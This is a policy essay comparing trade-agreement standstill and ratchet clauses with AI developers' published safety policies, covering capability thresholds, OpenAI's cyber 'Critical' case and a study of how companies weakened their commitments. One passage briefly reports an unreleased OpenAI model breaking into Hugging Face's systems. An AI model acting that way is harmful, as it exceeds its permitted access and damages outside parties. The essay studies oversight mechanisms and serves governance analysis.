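# Ratchet and standstill clauses for AI safety commitments

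## What the clauses do and what they would bind

Standstill and ratchet clauses are terms of trade agreements that limit how far a party may go back on market access it has already granted. A *standstill clause* commits a party not to fall below the level in force on a fixed date, usually the date of signature or entry into force. A *ratchet clause* commits it not to fall below the most demanding level it has reached so far, so each voluntary step sets a new minimum. Both names are trade officials' shorthand. The Canadian union NUPGE, a critic of the mechanisms, notes that neither word appears in the texts of three large agreements that contain such clauses.

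Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety commitments that they remain free to rewrite. A clause modeled on those in trade agreements would still let a developer revise its commitments, but not weaken them below a floor. Whether this would help depends largely on how the floor moves and what happens if it is set at the wrong level.

### One number, three moves

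Suppose a country licenses 5 foreign banks on the day it signs a trade agreement. Two years later the government voluntarily raises the number to 8. Then a new government takes office and wants to go back to 6.

Suppose a country promises a level of 5, later moves to 8, and then wants to drop to 6. A standstill clause allows this because 6 is still above the promised 5. The country could even return to 5, and only a cut below 5 would break the promise. A ratchet clause forbids the drop because the move to 8 reset the floor, even though no treaty required that move and nobody negotiated over it.

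| Move | Licences granted | Floor under a standstill | Floor under a ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Voluntary opening | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Wish to return | 6 | 5, so the country may | 8, so it may not |

The European Commission's *Services and investment in EU trade deals* (2016) gives a similar example about foreign ownership of companies. A party that promised to allow 30% and later allowed 40% can return to 30% under a standstill, but has to stay at 40% under a ratchet.

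Trade agreements list each party's commitments and exclusions in an annex called a *schedule*. For trade in goods, the entries are usually maximum tariffs, according to the World Trade Organization's *Goods schedules*. An entry that keeps a measure or subject outside the commitment is a *reservation*. In its agreement with Canada, for example, the EU reserved the right to adopt any measure on collecting, purifying and distributing water. No clause in that agreement can block later restrictions on these activities, because the EU kept them out of its commitments.

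Two levels are easy to confuse here: the *bound level*, which a party has promised to keep, and the *applied level*, which it practises. In tariffs, as the WTO explains, bound rates are legal ceilings, while applied rates are what governments actually charge, which can be lower. In the bank example, the country's applied level rises from 5 to 8, and the country would like to lower it to 6. Under a standstill, its bound level stays at 5. Under a ratchet, the bound level rises with the applied level but never falls with it, so ordinary practice changes what the country owes.

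### What a frontier safety policy promises

In AI, these clauses would most naturally bind a developer's *frontier safety policy*, the published document that says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for such capabilities, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision.

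Many of the promises in these policies are what a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer calls if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay release or development if it needs time to implement them.

The "if" is a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. The primer's example is a model that could coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Evaluations are used to find out whether a model has reached the threshold, but nobody can test this ability directly, so testers mostly use easier tasks, such as chemistry and biology questions. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. The primer therefore suggests leaving a buffer and acting once tests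 indicate that a model is near the threshold.

The "then" is a *safeguard*, a protective measure the policy requires, such as filters against misuse or security for the model weights. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and a thief who had them could strip out the developer's controls. The last part requires the developer to hold the model back if the safeguard is not ready.

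OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model crosses it if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers do not know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also crosses it if it can invent a new kind of attack and carry it out against a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's concern is that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. If a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

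The framework does not list safeguards for the Critical level and contains only a promise to do so later. For High, one level down, it lists security controls, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use.

OpenAI had to use this entry in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in expert-led tests the model chained unknown flaws into a full compromise of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary account to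 complete control of a hardened operating system. On 28 August, OpenAI had restarted a large training run that it had been holding back. Some training had also stopped for two weeks, but OpenAI attributes that pause to a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

It is hard to show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the standards, and OpenAI wants to carry on. Elsewhere the framework makes a stronger demand, that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership also decides whether that demand is met, with a board committee overseeing it. A clause that froze the entry on the halt word for word would still have left the standards unspecified.

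On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. Neither a standstill nor a ratchet would prevent a stricter version. The timing still matters, because an if-then commitment constrains a developer relatively little until a model meets its condition, which is also when the developer has most reason to edit it.

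### The reversal

In trade, these clauses stop governments from adding restrictions. In AI safety, they would stop developers from removing them.

If the same figures refer to foreign banks, cutting the number from 8 to 6 is a new restriction on business, and a ratchet blocks it. If they refer to the outside safety tests that a developer commissions before each release, the same cut lifts a restriction on business, and the ratchet keeps that restriction in force.

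The two kinds of ratchet make different mistakes hard to undo. A government under a trade ratchet may be unable to restore a protection it regrets removing, which is roughly what NUPGE fears for public services. The European Commission's *Positive and negative listing* points out, though, that a government can still introduce rules in a sector it has opened if they treat foreign and domestic firms alike, such as capital requirements for banks or standards of treatment for patients. A developer under a safety ratchet could add any precaution at any time but would have no easy way to drop one that proved useless. Often that would only waste money, but it could also reduce safety if the useless precaution took up the time of people who could be doing more useful work.

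The WTO's handbook on schedules describes members as having "paid" for a tariff cut by offering a cut of their own, so each promise has a counterparty that gave something for it and will complain if it is withdrawn. A developer writes its safety policy alone, so there is no such counterparty. Trade reservations also usually cite the laws they cover, which anyone can look up, whereas much of a developer's applied level is internal practice, so outsiders can't always see where the floor is.

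Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to having one of these clauses, though not quite. A rewrite in February removed the company's earlier unilateral promise to pause. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy promises filters at least as robust as the company's first set, which is effectively a standstill. It adds that Anthropic "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". This could mean measures at least as robust as the original protections, which would be the same standstill, or at least as robust as whatever protections are running at the moment, which would be a fairly strict ratchet. In either case, Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the whole policy, including this promise, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

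### When the lower number is stricter

*Tightening* a commitment means changing it so that it demands more of the party that made it, and *loosening* means changing it so that it demands less. For simplicity, the examples so far have used higher numbers for more demanding commitments, but a lower number can also be more demanding. In trade, for example, a country tightens its commitments by lowering a tariff ceiling or by raising the permitted share of foreign ownership.

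In safety policies, thresholds are the usual source of confusion about which changes tighten a commitment. Lowering a capability threshold tightens the policy, because weaker models then cross it and safeguards are required earlier. Raising the required level of security also tightens it, because the developer has to keep out stronger attackers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes two numbers that have to move in opposite directions to tighten it. A model can meet the threshold by replacing the company's whole research staff at a cost within a factor of 5. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress runs at double its expected rate and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Tightening the threshold would mean raising the first number, so that even expensive replacements count, or lowering the second.

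| Commitment | Figure | A tighter figure | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: speed-up in AI progress that meets the threshold | 2 times | 1.5 times | A smaller speed-up is enough |
| Anthropic: relative cost at which models count as replacing research staff | Within 5 times | Within 10 times | Costlier replacements count |
| OpenAI: time for a generational improvement that counts as Critical | One fifth of the 2024 time | One third | A smaller speed-up is enough |
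| Anthropic: security it recommends to the industry for the most dangerous models | About level 4 on the scale of RAND, a research organisation | Level 5 | Stronger attackers must fail |

Even a number with an obvious direction can be a misleading measure of strictness. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from 3 months to 6. This loosened the commitment on paper, since the company now owed fewer tests. Anthropic (2026) says in its version history that the shorter interval risked rushed, lower-quality testing, and that may be right. A clause based only on the interval would have forbidden the change.

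### What a drafter has to decide

Drafters could start with the wording that trade agreements use to stop parties from weakening their commitments, and with the record of what AI companies have changed in their policies and whether each change tightened or loosened them. They would then draw up the schedule, deciding which promises to include, which to exclude by reservation, and who rules on whether a change tightens or loosens an entry. The choice between a standstill and a ratchet comes after that, because a ratchet can't lock in improvements to an entry that is too vague to show whether it has been tightened.

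A one-way rule needs a way to handle mistakes and a way to handle pressure, and it is better to draft the two separately. A *correction procedure* is a fixed process for changing a binding commitment because it was mistaken, not because it is inconvenient. A commitment might count as mistaken if it sets a threshold that no available test can measure. An *escape clause* lets a party suspend or relax a commitment under stated conditions. For AI developers, the pressing condition is a competitor that operates without the safeguards. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not binding itself alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

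Something also has to make these clauses binding, and what holds a company to a minimum standard it wrote for itself may differ from what would hold a state to a pledge or a treaty. The main objection to the clauses applies to all of these decisions. The field is so young that some thresholds will be wrong, and a one-way rule can lock them in.

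## How trade agreements write standstill and ratchet clauses

The legal basis for the tariff ceilings in trade schedules is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, now part of the World Trade Organization's rules. The ceilings work like a standstill because a member that later lowers its tariff keeps its old ceiling. They differ only in that negotiators can set the ceiling well above the tariff in force when they sign.

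Brazil has bound its tariff on every product, which means it has promised not to exceed a set ceiling. According to the WTO's *Tariff & Trade Data*, these ceilings average 31.4%, while the tariffs Brazil charged in 2025 averaged 12.0%. Brazil could therefore raise its average tariff to more than two and a half times its 2025 level without exceeding those ceilings. The gap between a lax bound level and a stricter applied level is called *binding overhang*, and it lets a party loosen its policy without breaking its promise.

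Overhang varies widely between countries. The figures below come from *World Tariff Profiles 2025*, a yearbook that the WTO publishes with ITC and UNCTAD, two trade bodies linked to the United Nations.

| Member | Share of products bound | Average bound tariff | Average applied tariff, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| China | 100% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Chile | 100% | 25.1% | 6.0% |
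| Brazil | 100% | 31.4% | 12.0% |
| Bangladesh | 17.6% | 155.1% | 14.1% |

The EU has almost no room to raise tariffs across the board. Chile has a lot, since its ceiling is above 15% on practically every product and it charges no more than 15% on any of them. Bangladesh's two averages describe different sets of goods, because it has promised no ceiling on more than four fifths of its products and can charge what it likes on those. Countries can also exceed their ceilings, as the US did in 2025 and 2026. Overhang is a separate problem, because it lets a country reverse course sharply without breaking its commitments. Like Chile, an AI developer whose actual safeguards are far better than those in its published policy has room to weaken them sharply without breaking that policy.

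### What silence means in a schedule

The barriers to trade in services are laws, such as a limit on the number of licences or a cap on foreign ownership, because services don't pass through a customs post where governments could charge a tariff. A services schedule therefore has to describe laws.

Members of the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995, have used a *positive list*, in which a government commits itself only in the sectors it writes down. The agreement distinguishes four ways of supplying a service: across the border, to a customer who travels, through a local office, and by sending staff. For each of these, the government makes one entry on market access (limits on how many firms may operate or how much they may sell, for instance) and one on national treatment (treating foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones), so each listed sector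 has eight entries. Adlung and Mamdouh (2013) report in *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services* that the standard classification has about 155 subsectors, and that the United States had made commitments in 110 of them, Japan in 112 and the EU in 115.

The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 instead used a *negative list*, under which every sector is open unless a government has entered a reservation for it.

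A government that forgets to include a sector in a positive list keeps its freedom in that sector, but one that forgets to include a restrictive law in a negative list is in breach from the first day. A positive list also normally leaves out services that have not been invented yet, while a negative list covers them automatically unless a reservation is broad enough to exempt them.

Positive lists have produced overhang in services too. Adlung and Mamdouh cite an estimate that GATS commitments were about 2.3 times as restrictive as the rules governments applied. Members' offers in the Doha Round, the WTO negotiations that began in 2001, would have cut the ratio only to 1.9.

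A standstill removes the overhang that exists on its date, and it can be used in either kind of list. South Korea included one in its GATS schedule for financial services, so in the areas it committed, it may keep only the restrictions that were in place on 31 August 1997. About 30 other members, counting the 15 countries then in the EU as one, used a common template for financial services that also lets them keep only existing restrictions.

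In 2013 no GATS schedule contained a ratchet, but Adlung and Mamdouh trace the idea to the beginnings of the trading system. When governments first applied the GATT, they had to follow much of it only so far as their existing legislation allowed. A dispute panel confirmed in 1984 that old laws could stay, but that a country that had brought an old law closer to the GATT could not move it away again.

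### Article 9.12, phrase by phrase

The Trans-Pacific Partnership contains a short, modern ratchet clause. The United States withdrew from this twelve-country agreement in 2017, and the other eleven countries kept most of its text in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) of 2018.

The investment chapter in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* contains four relevant obligations. A government must treat foreign investors no worse than its own, and no worse than investors from any other country. It may not impose certain conditions on them, such as a minimum share of local content. It also may not require senior managers to have a particular nationality.

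Every country has laws that break these rules, which trade lawyers call non-conforming measures. Article 9.12 exempts them on the following terms:

- An existing law of a central or regional government is exempt if the government lists it in Annex I. Existing local laws are exempt without a listing.
- The exemption continues if the government keeps the law or promptly renews it.
- An amendment is exempt too, but only so far as it does not "decrease the conformity" of the law with the four obligations, compared with how the law stood "immediately before the amendment".

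The words "immediately before the amendment" make this clause a ratchet. Each amendment is judged against the law then in force, so each liberalisation becomes the baseline for the next amendment.

The article works by removing an exemption, not by directly forbidding a government to restrict foreign investors again. If a government makes an exempt law more restrictive, the added restriction is not exempt, and the government has to defend it against an obligation that it plainly breaks.

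Annex II is for subjects in which a government wants to stay free to regulate. It lists sectors and activities instead of particular laws, and it exempts any current or future measure the government "adopts or maintains" there. Neither a standstill nor a ratchet applies. The only limit is that a government using an Annex II reservation for a new law may not force a foreign investor to sell an existing investment because of the investor's nationality.

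The word "conformity" in this clause depends on a known rule to conform to, which trade has and AI safety mostly lacks. In trade, the rule is equal treatment of foreign and domestic investors. A 65% ownership cap is closer to that fixed end point than a 49% cap, and once the cap is gone, the ratchet has no restriction left to apply to. A developer's safeguards have no agreed end point. Anyone who copied Article 9.12 into a safety policy would have to say what the safeguards should conform to, or the clause would give no way to tell an improvement from a relapse.

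### Viet Nam's cap on rail freight

The explanatory notes to Annex I, also in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, set out what each entry must contain. Viet Nam's entry on railways is below, slightly shortened from the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2018).

| Element | Viet Nam's entry |
|---|---|
| Sector | Rail transport services |
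| Subsector | Passenger and freight transport |
| Obligation concerned | National treatment |
| Level of government | Central |
| Measures | Decree No. 140/2007 and administrative measures |
| Description | Foreign investors may hold at most 49% of a rail freight business; no foreign investment in passenger rail |

The 49% cap breaks the national treatment rule, since Vietnamese investors face no such limit, but the entry exempts it. Suppose Viet Nam raises the cap to 65%. The exemption covers the change because the new cap is closer to equal treatment than the version immediately before the amendment. Three years later, a new minister wants to return to 49%. The version immediately before this second amendment is the 65% cap, so the change would decrease conformity and the exemption would not cover it. Nor would it cover a cut to 60%.

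Annex I would still list 49%, though, because the explanatory notes define a listed measure as the law as it stood when the agreement took effect, and the ratchet does not change the entry. Anyone who read only the treaty would find the wrong floor. To find the right one, they would have to trace every change in Vietnamese law since then, which is tedious but possible because governments publish their decrees.

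Investors also have a reason to watch for breaches. An investor from another member country who wanted 60% of a freight company, and lost money because Viet Nam had returned to a 49% limit, could take the government to arbitration. The investor would first have to request consultations and wait six months. It would have to prove its loss and bring the claim within three and a half years of learning of both the breach and the loss.

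Other entries in Viet Nam's schedule show how much depends on the drafting. In road freight the cap is also 49%, but the government may go up to 51% "subject to the needs of the market", considering factors such as new jobs and advanced technology. If it approves 51% for one company and refuses it to the next, it has arguably not amended the rule, because the rule gave it that discretion from the start. The ratchet therefore has little to lock in. An entry on certain financial services reads "All existing non-conforming measures", which protects all the existing restrictions without describing any of them. In a later dispute, the parties would first have to establish what the old rules were.

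Viet Nam also made sure that partly relaxing a restriction would not oblige it to relax the rest. Its schedule bars foreign companies from opening branches in most sectors, with a note that lifting the bar in one sector does not require lifting it in all of them. A similar note covers state trading enterprises. Without such notes, an investor might argue that a partial change applied to the whole entry.

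In some sectors, Viet Nam promised to loosen its restrictions later. It kept a 49% cap on foreign ownership of electronic games businesses, but undertook to allow 51% for online games within two years and to remove the cap after five. Adlung and Mamdouh call these phase-in commitments, and found them in the schedules of 26 countries, or 90% of those that joined the WTO between 1996 and 2012. A phase-in commitment requires a government to loosen restrictions by a certain date, whereas a ratchet only stops it from reversing any loosening it chooses to make.

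### A three-year trial period

A government may decide not to try a liberalisation that it knows will be permanent. Annex 9-I of the same agreement let Viet Nam avoid this problem for its first three years.

During that time, Global Affairs Canada's text compares each amendment with the measure "as it existed at the date of entry into force" of the agreement for Viet Nam. This substitution turns the ratchet into a standstill, so Viet Nam could raise the rail freight cap from 49% to 65% and then return it to 49%, but not lower it to 40%.

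Viet Nam had to give the other members details of any such reversal at least 90 days in advance. It also could not withdraw a right or benefit from an investor who had taken "any concrete action" in reliance on that right or benefit. If a Japanese company had bought 60% of a freight business while the cap stood at 65%, it would keep its 60%, and the restored cap would apply only to investors who had not yet acted.

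When the three years ended, the ordinary ratchet rule took over, starting from the law then in force. For Viet Nam the agreement took effect in January 2019, so the ratchet has applied since January 2022. If the cap had stood at 65% on that day, Viet Nam could not have lowered it again. A government in this position has reason to experiment early, but also to reverse, just before the deadline, any experiment it still doubts. The design lets governments find and reverse mistakes, but only those that appear within three years.

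The protection for reliance would need some thought before it was applied to AI. Investors rely on a government's liberalisation by spending money, and the annex protects them individually. The people who rely on a developer's safeguard are mostly members of the public who have never heard of it. They take no "concrete action", and nobody can preserve the safeguard for them while removing it for everyone else. The 90 days' notice would be much easier to apply to AI.

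### Ratchets for chosen sectors

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) joins China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand with the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN. Only some of these governments were used to negative lists, so they agreed that each could choose whether to use one. The resulting text, in the World Trade Institute's *Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement* (2020), is more selective than the Trans-Pacific one.

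A country that chooses the negative list enters its existing restrictions in List A, the equivalent of Annex I, where a ratchet applies in almost the same words as in Article 9.12. List B, the equivalent of Annex II, covers subjects on which the country remains free to add restrictions.

A country that chooses the positive list lists the sectors it will commit, as under GATS, and marks some of them "FL" for future liberalisation. In a marked sector, it may keep only existing restrictions, which is a standstill. If it relaxes one, it may not tighten it again, which is a ratchet. In an unmarked sector, it is bound by its written commitment but not by later improvements. The Philippines, for example, marked sectors this way, according to the Center for WTO and International Trade's *The Philippines' commitments on services market liberalization under RCEP*.

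Under List A, the ratchet covers every listed restriction unless the government has put the subject into List B, whereas under the FL system it covers only the sectors the government marks. The agreement sets no minimum number of marked sectors and does not require ASEAN's least developed countries to mark any, so a cautious government could comply by marking very few.

RCEP can also make the applied level visible without binding it. A positive-list country can publish a "transparency list" of its existing restrictions in the sectors it has committed, instead of promising other members the best treatment it gives anyone. The country must submit an accurate list and keep it up to date. But the list creates no obligations, the country remains free to change the laws on it, and nobody can bring a dispute over it. For a developer unwilling to bind its internal safeguards, publishing a similar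 list would be a fairly easy first step and would let outsiders measure the overhang.

The positive lists are temporary. Each country using one had to propose a negative list within three years of the agreement taking effect and must complete the change within six. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have 12 years to propose one and 15 to complete the change. The new schedule must be at least as liberal as the old one, so the standstill still applies after the change of format. Other members may check the draft for this but may not use the check to demand new concessions, and the country itself may correct "ambiguities, omissions, or errors" during the process. Requiring the new text to be at least as strong as the old one is sensible for any commitment whose whole text is replaced from time to time, because a rewrite can easily drop or weaken a promise.

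### Whether the type of list matters

Supporters say negative lists produce more open markets. At first glance, the numbers support this. Adlung and Mamdouh compared regional trade agreements with the commitments the same countries had already made under GATS.

| Average across agreements | 19 positive-list agreements | 21 negative-list agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Market access commitments better than under GATS | 26.6% | 57.9% |
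| National treatment commitments better than under GATS | 21.9% | 62.2% |
| Market access commitments worse than under GATS | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| National treatment commitments worse than under GATS | 3.5% | 4.7% |

Adlung and Mamdouh, who worked in the WTO's services division, doubt that the choice of list caused the difference. Countries with few GATS commitments, which can easily improve on them, are well represented among those that signed negative-list agreements. Governments that already wanted an ambitious agreement may also have preferred the negative list. And negative-list agreements were more likely to fall short of GATS in places. Even after allowing for clauses in some agreements that carry over the better GATS treatment, 70% of the negative-list agreements did so, against 48% of the positive-list ones.

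Adlung and Mamdouh conclude that political will decides the outcome and that the list is a way of recording it. Individual cases support this argument better than the averages do. Korea and Singapore used a positive list and improved on GATS in 62% of market access commitments, more than the average negative-list agreement, while Mexico and Nicaragua used a negative list and improved on it in 0.6%. Moldova joined the WTO with an ordinary positive list and made commitments in 147 of the 155 or so subsectors. Adlung and Mamdouh also argued that nothing technical prevented a positive list from containing a ratchet, which RCEP's FL entries confirmed seven years later.

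Their comparison, however, counts what governments promised at signature, and a ratchet takes effect only afterwards. A low count of improvements therefore does not show whether a later government tried to backtrack and could not.

The promises also changed less than one might assume. In the WTO's extended negotiations on financial services, which ended in 1997, most participants brought their commitments into line with the rules they already applied. The telecommunications talks, which ended the same year, went further and locked in reforms that were still under way. The financial services commitments removed overhang without changing practice, so they gave foreign banks assurance. That can be valuable, because a bank deciding whether to open a subsidiary abroad cares about the rules in ten years' time as well as today's.

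### The worry about public services

Critics such as NUPGE object to this assurance because it would stop a government from re-closing a public service to private foreign companies after a bad experience with them.

Viet Nam's Annex I schedule bars foreign investors from owning or operating power transmission facilities, which belong to the state company EVN. Suppose the government changed the law to let a foreign company run one line as a trial. If the company ran the line badly and the government restored the full ban, Article 9.12 would not protect the restored ban, because restoring it would be a step away from equal treatment. It is unclear whether the government could avoid this by writing an end date into the trial law, since the article deals only with amendments, renewals and continuations.

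The European Commission replies that governments can still use reservations and even-handed regulation. The Trans-Pacific text also allows some reversals. Its national treatment rules do not apply to government procurement or subsidies, so a government that pays foreign contractors to provide a service can go back to hiring domestic ones. A government can also nationalise a foreign company for a public purpose if it does so without discrimination, follows due process and pays fair market value.

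Article 9.16 does little to answer the critics. It preserves a government's right to adopt environmental, health and other regulatory measures, but only those "otherwise consistent with this Chapter". A measure that breaches the ratchet isn't consistent with the chapter, so Article 9.16 doesn't protect it.

The critics therefore have a good case about services in Annex I but a weak one about those in Annex II. The evidence also somewhat favours them on whether governments put each service in the right annex. Adlung and Mamdouh concede that a negative list can bind more than a government intended, because ministries may not realise that a trade negotiation affects "their" sectors, though they don't regard this as a reason to prefer either kind of list. They also cite studies in which close to 20% of GATS commitments did not fully follow the rules for writing schedules, even though those were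 positive lists, where officials had chosen each sector deliberately.

Such errors are easy to fix only when they are errors of form. In the Doha Round, members could correct flawed entries provided they did not change the scope or substance of the commitment. Under Article XXI of the GATS, a member that wants to withdraw a commitment must negotiate with the members affected. Under the Trans-Pacific text, moving a service from Annex I to Annex II requires a treaty amendment, even if it has become clear that the service was listed in the wrong annex.

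## How AI companies have revised their safety policies

An AI company can withdraw a safety commitment by publishing a new version of its policy, whereas a government must negotiate to withdraw a GATS commitment. By July 2026, seven companies had revised their policies at least once. In the twelve revisions that have been publicly documented in detail, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the policy.

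For *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the safety policies of all twelve developers that have published one, along with each company's explanations of its revisions. Five had issued only one version. The other seven had made nineteen revisions in total, and Zhu examined twelve of those revisions commitment by commitment. Most of the rest were Anthropic revisions that came with a *redline*, a marked-up copy showing every change to the text.

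In the first version of its policy, for example, Microsoft promised to hold a discussion every six months on how to improve the framework. In the February 2026 version, it promised to hold one at least every twelve months. Zhu matched the two sentences and recorded one weakened commitment. Zhu's other categories were retained, strengthened, removed, relocated to another document and newly added. Zhu ignored rewording that didn't change the obligation.

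The older versions contained 536 commitments. Of these, 306 changed in substance, including 230 that were weakened, removed or relocated. The table gives the totals for each company, including Naver, a South Korean internet company.

| Company | Revisions traced | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 103 | 88% | 48 |
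| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 30 | 94% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 23 | 59% | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 24 | 11 | 46% | 57 |
| xAI | 4 | 66 | 43 | 65% | 22 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 9 | 69% | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 15 | 11 | 73% | 9 |
| All | 12 | 306 | 230 | 75% | 173 |

The 75% figure excludes new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a tightening, loosening makes up just under half of all changes. This is a generous count, because Zhu's definition of a commitment includes statements that a company "may" do something. But Zhu also counts a change as a weakening if it loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another. Excluding these 54 changes lowers the 75% to 70%.

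Every change also counts once, however much it matters. Microsoft's less frequent discussions weigh as much in the total as Anthropic's promise to pause.

### What the companies told their readers

Zhu also asked whether a reader could learn from the company's own account of a revision alone that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 changes, including additions, and for 64% of these the company's account did not make clear both the change and its direction.

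This strict figure includes many changes that the company hinted at by naming the kind of commitment involved without saying what had happened to it. The company gave no hint of 30% of the changes.

Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its definitions, but its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research became less specific. The old version referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new one refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without the 2x example or the 2020-2024 baseline.

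In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The second has only a clause on outside evaluation that leaves the matter to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes does not mention this. Meta was more open about a bigger change, stating in its list that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A year earlier, though, Meta had replaced its policy file with an altered one under the same version number, and the new file no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most capable ones.

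Long explanations don't seem to help readers much in identifying what changed. Zhu counted more than 14,000 words of explanation for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, but they left 58 of its 86 changes unidentified on the strict standard. The redline Anthropic published for its next, much smaller revision did better. It marked all five changes that Zhu found, while the company's written explanation missed or blurred two of them.

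Companies were also less clear about weakening their policies than about strengthening them. By the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If hints count as disclosure, those figures fall to 33% and 30%. So companies were about as likely to at least hint at a weakening as at a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write lists of changes may simply be enthusiastic about the new features.

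Vague accounts of policy changes would make any one-way rule harder to enforce. No one can object to a weakened commitment until someone notices the change, and an auditor who works only from the latest text will take the weakened version as the standard.

### How far to trust the figures

A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, first coded all 710 entries. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude models also repeated the coding three times, recoded the disputed entries without seeing the earlier answers, and coded a separate sample of fifty. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements, and no other human coded anything independently.

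The overall direction of change, toward weaker policies, stayed the same under these checks. In the sample of fifty entries, the weakening share was 77% and 78% when coded by two other Claude models, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. Re-examining the disputed entries lowered the overall share only from 77% to 75%.

The disclosure figures are less reliable. The same re-examination cut the share of changes with no indication at all from 53% to 30%, because Zhu reclassified many of them as hints. The strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The two other models' agreement with Zhu on whether changes were disclosed, hinted at or undisclosed was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

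Anthropic also makes the model that helped to code its policy changes, which could have biased the coding in the company's favour. Any such bias can't have been very strong, since 88% of Anthropic's changes were coded as loosening. Zhu has released the texts and codes, so readers can check any entry.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than any other company, and its record includes the best-known loosening of all.

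The first version, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. According to the text Zhu reproduces, following this scheme implied that the company would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, omitted that sentence. If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, Anthropic would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. In its list of changes, Anthropic said the new version maintained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This was partly true,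 because Anthropic kept a narrower promise. As late as version 2.2, it said it would pause training if a model matched the capabilities of one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place.

The 2024 revision also dealt with requirements that Anthropic had failed to meet. The company admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The first policy had required a sixfold safety buffer so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and Anthropic said it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques.

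Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, mostly made additions, including a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Version 2.2, released on 14 May, changed a footnote to narrow the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time that same month.

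### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 and found that only nine had no substantive change, while 56 were weakened, removed or relocated.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Security not ready in time | Pause training until it is | No general promise to pause |
| Security against states | A company commitment, never clearly defined | A recommendation to the whole industry |
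| Deleting model weights | Promised in certain security cases | Dropped |
| Trigger for a full assessment | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | A report every three to six months |
| Lowest threshold for automating AI research | A model that can replace an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Protection against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 | ASL-3, or better |

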